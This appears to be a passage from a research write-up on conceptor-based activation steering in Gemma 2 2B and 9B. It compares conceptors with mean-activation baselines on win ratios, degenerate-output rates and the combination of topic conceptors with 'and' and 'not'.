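| Model and concept | Conceptor | Difference from neutral text | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B, political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B, depression | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
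| Gemma 2 9B, sentiment | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, political leaning | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, depression | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The advantage for sentiment is clear, but several of the others are small compared with the standard error of a win ratio on 500 prompts, which is about 0.02. The best settings had reached 0.82 for sentiment, but on the same 50 prompts used to compare them, so the new prompts give a more realistic estimate.

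One baseline adds the average of all the training activations, and the other subtracts the average activation for random sentences from that average before adding it. Unlike the usual additive methods, neither uses the difference between positive and negative examples, because Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wanted to steer toward a concept as a whole rather than toward one end of it. The results therefore do not show that conceptors beat standard CAA at making text more positive.

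The blended conceptor produced less broken text. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as degenerate if its average output was more than twice the normal length, which usually meant repetition. This happened in 13% of settings with the blended conceptor, 30% with the difference from neutral text and 58% with the mean activation. Replacing the activation with the conceptor's output steered more strongly but raised the share of degenerate settings to 38%.

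Conceptors can also be combined, which offers a way to deal with overlap. Where two conceptors share a principal direction, with gates γ₁ and γ₂, the "and" operation gives a new gate of

1 / (1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂ − 1)

and "not" replaces γ with 1 − γ. Gates of 0.9 and 0.5 combine to 0.47, and gates of 0.9 and 0.1 to only 0.10. In one experiment, a conceptor for abortion combined with "not" for LGBTQ rights, two topics whose subspaces overlap considerably, raised the average probability of answers about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27. It lowered the probability of answers about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. If overlap is what makes a concept hard to steer, removing the overlapping part in this way should make steering more reliable from one input to the next, but this experiment measured only averages.

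Judging by the win ratios, steering with a subspace still seems to fail on some individual inputs. The steered text failed to score higher on 28% of prompts in the best case, sentiment in Gemma 2 9B, and on 47% for political leaning in the smaller model. These figures come from free-form text, whose scores can vary for reasons unrelated to steering, so they are not directly comparable with Braun's study, in which a third of answers moved the wrong way.
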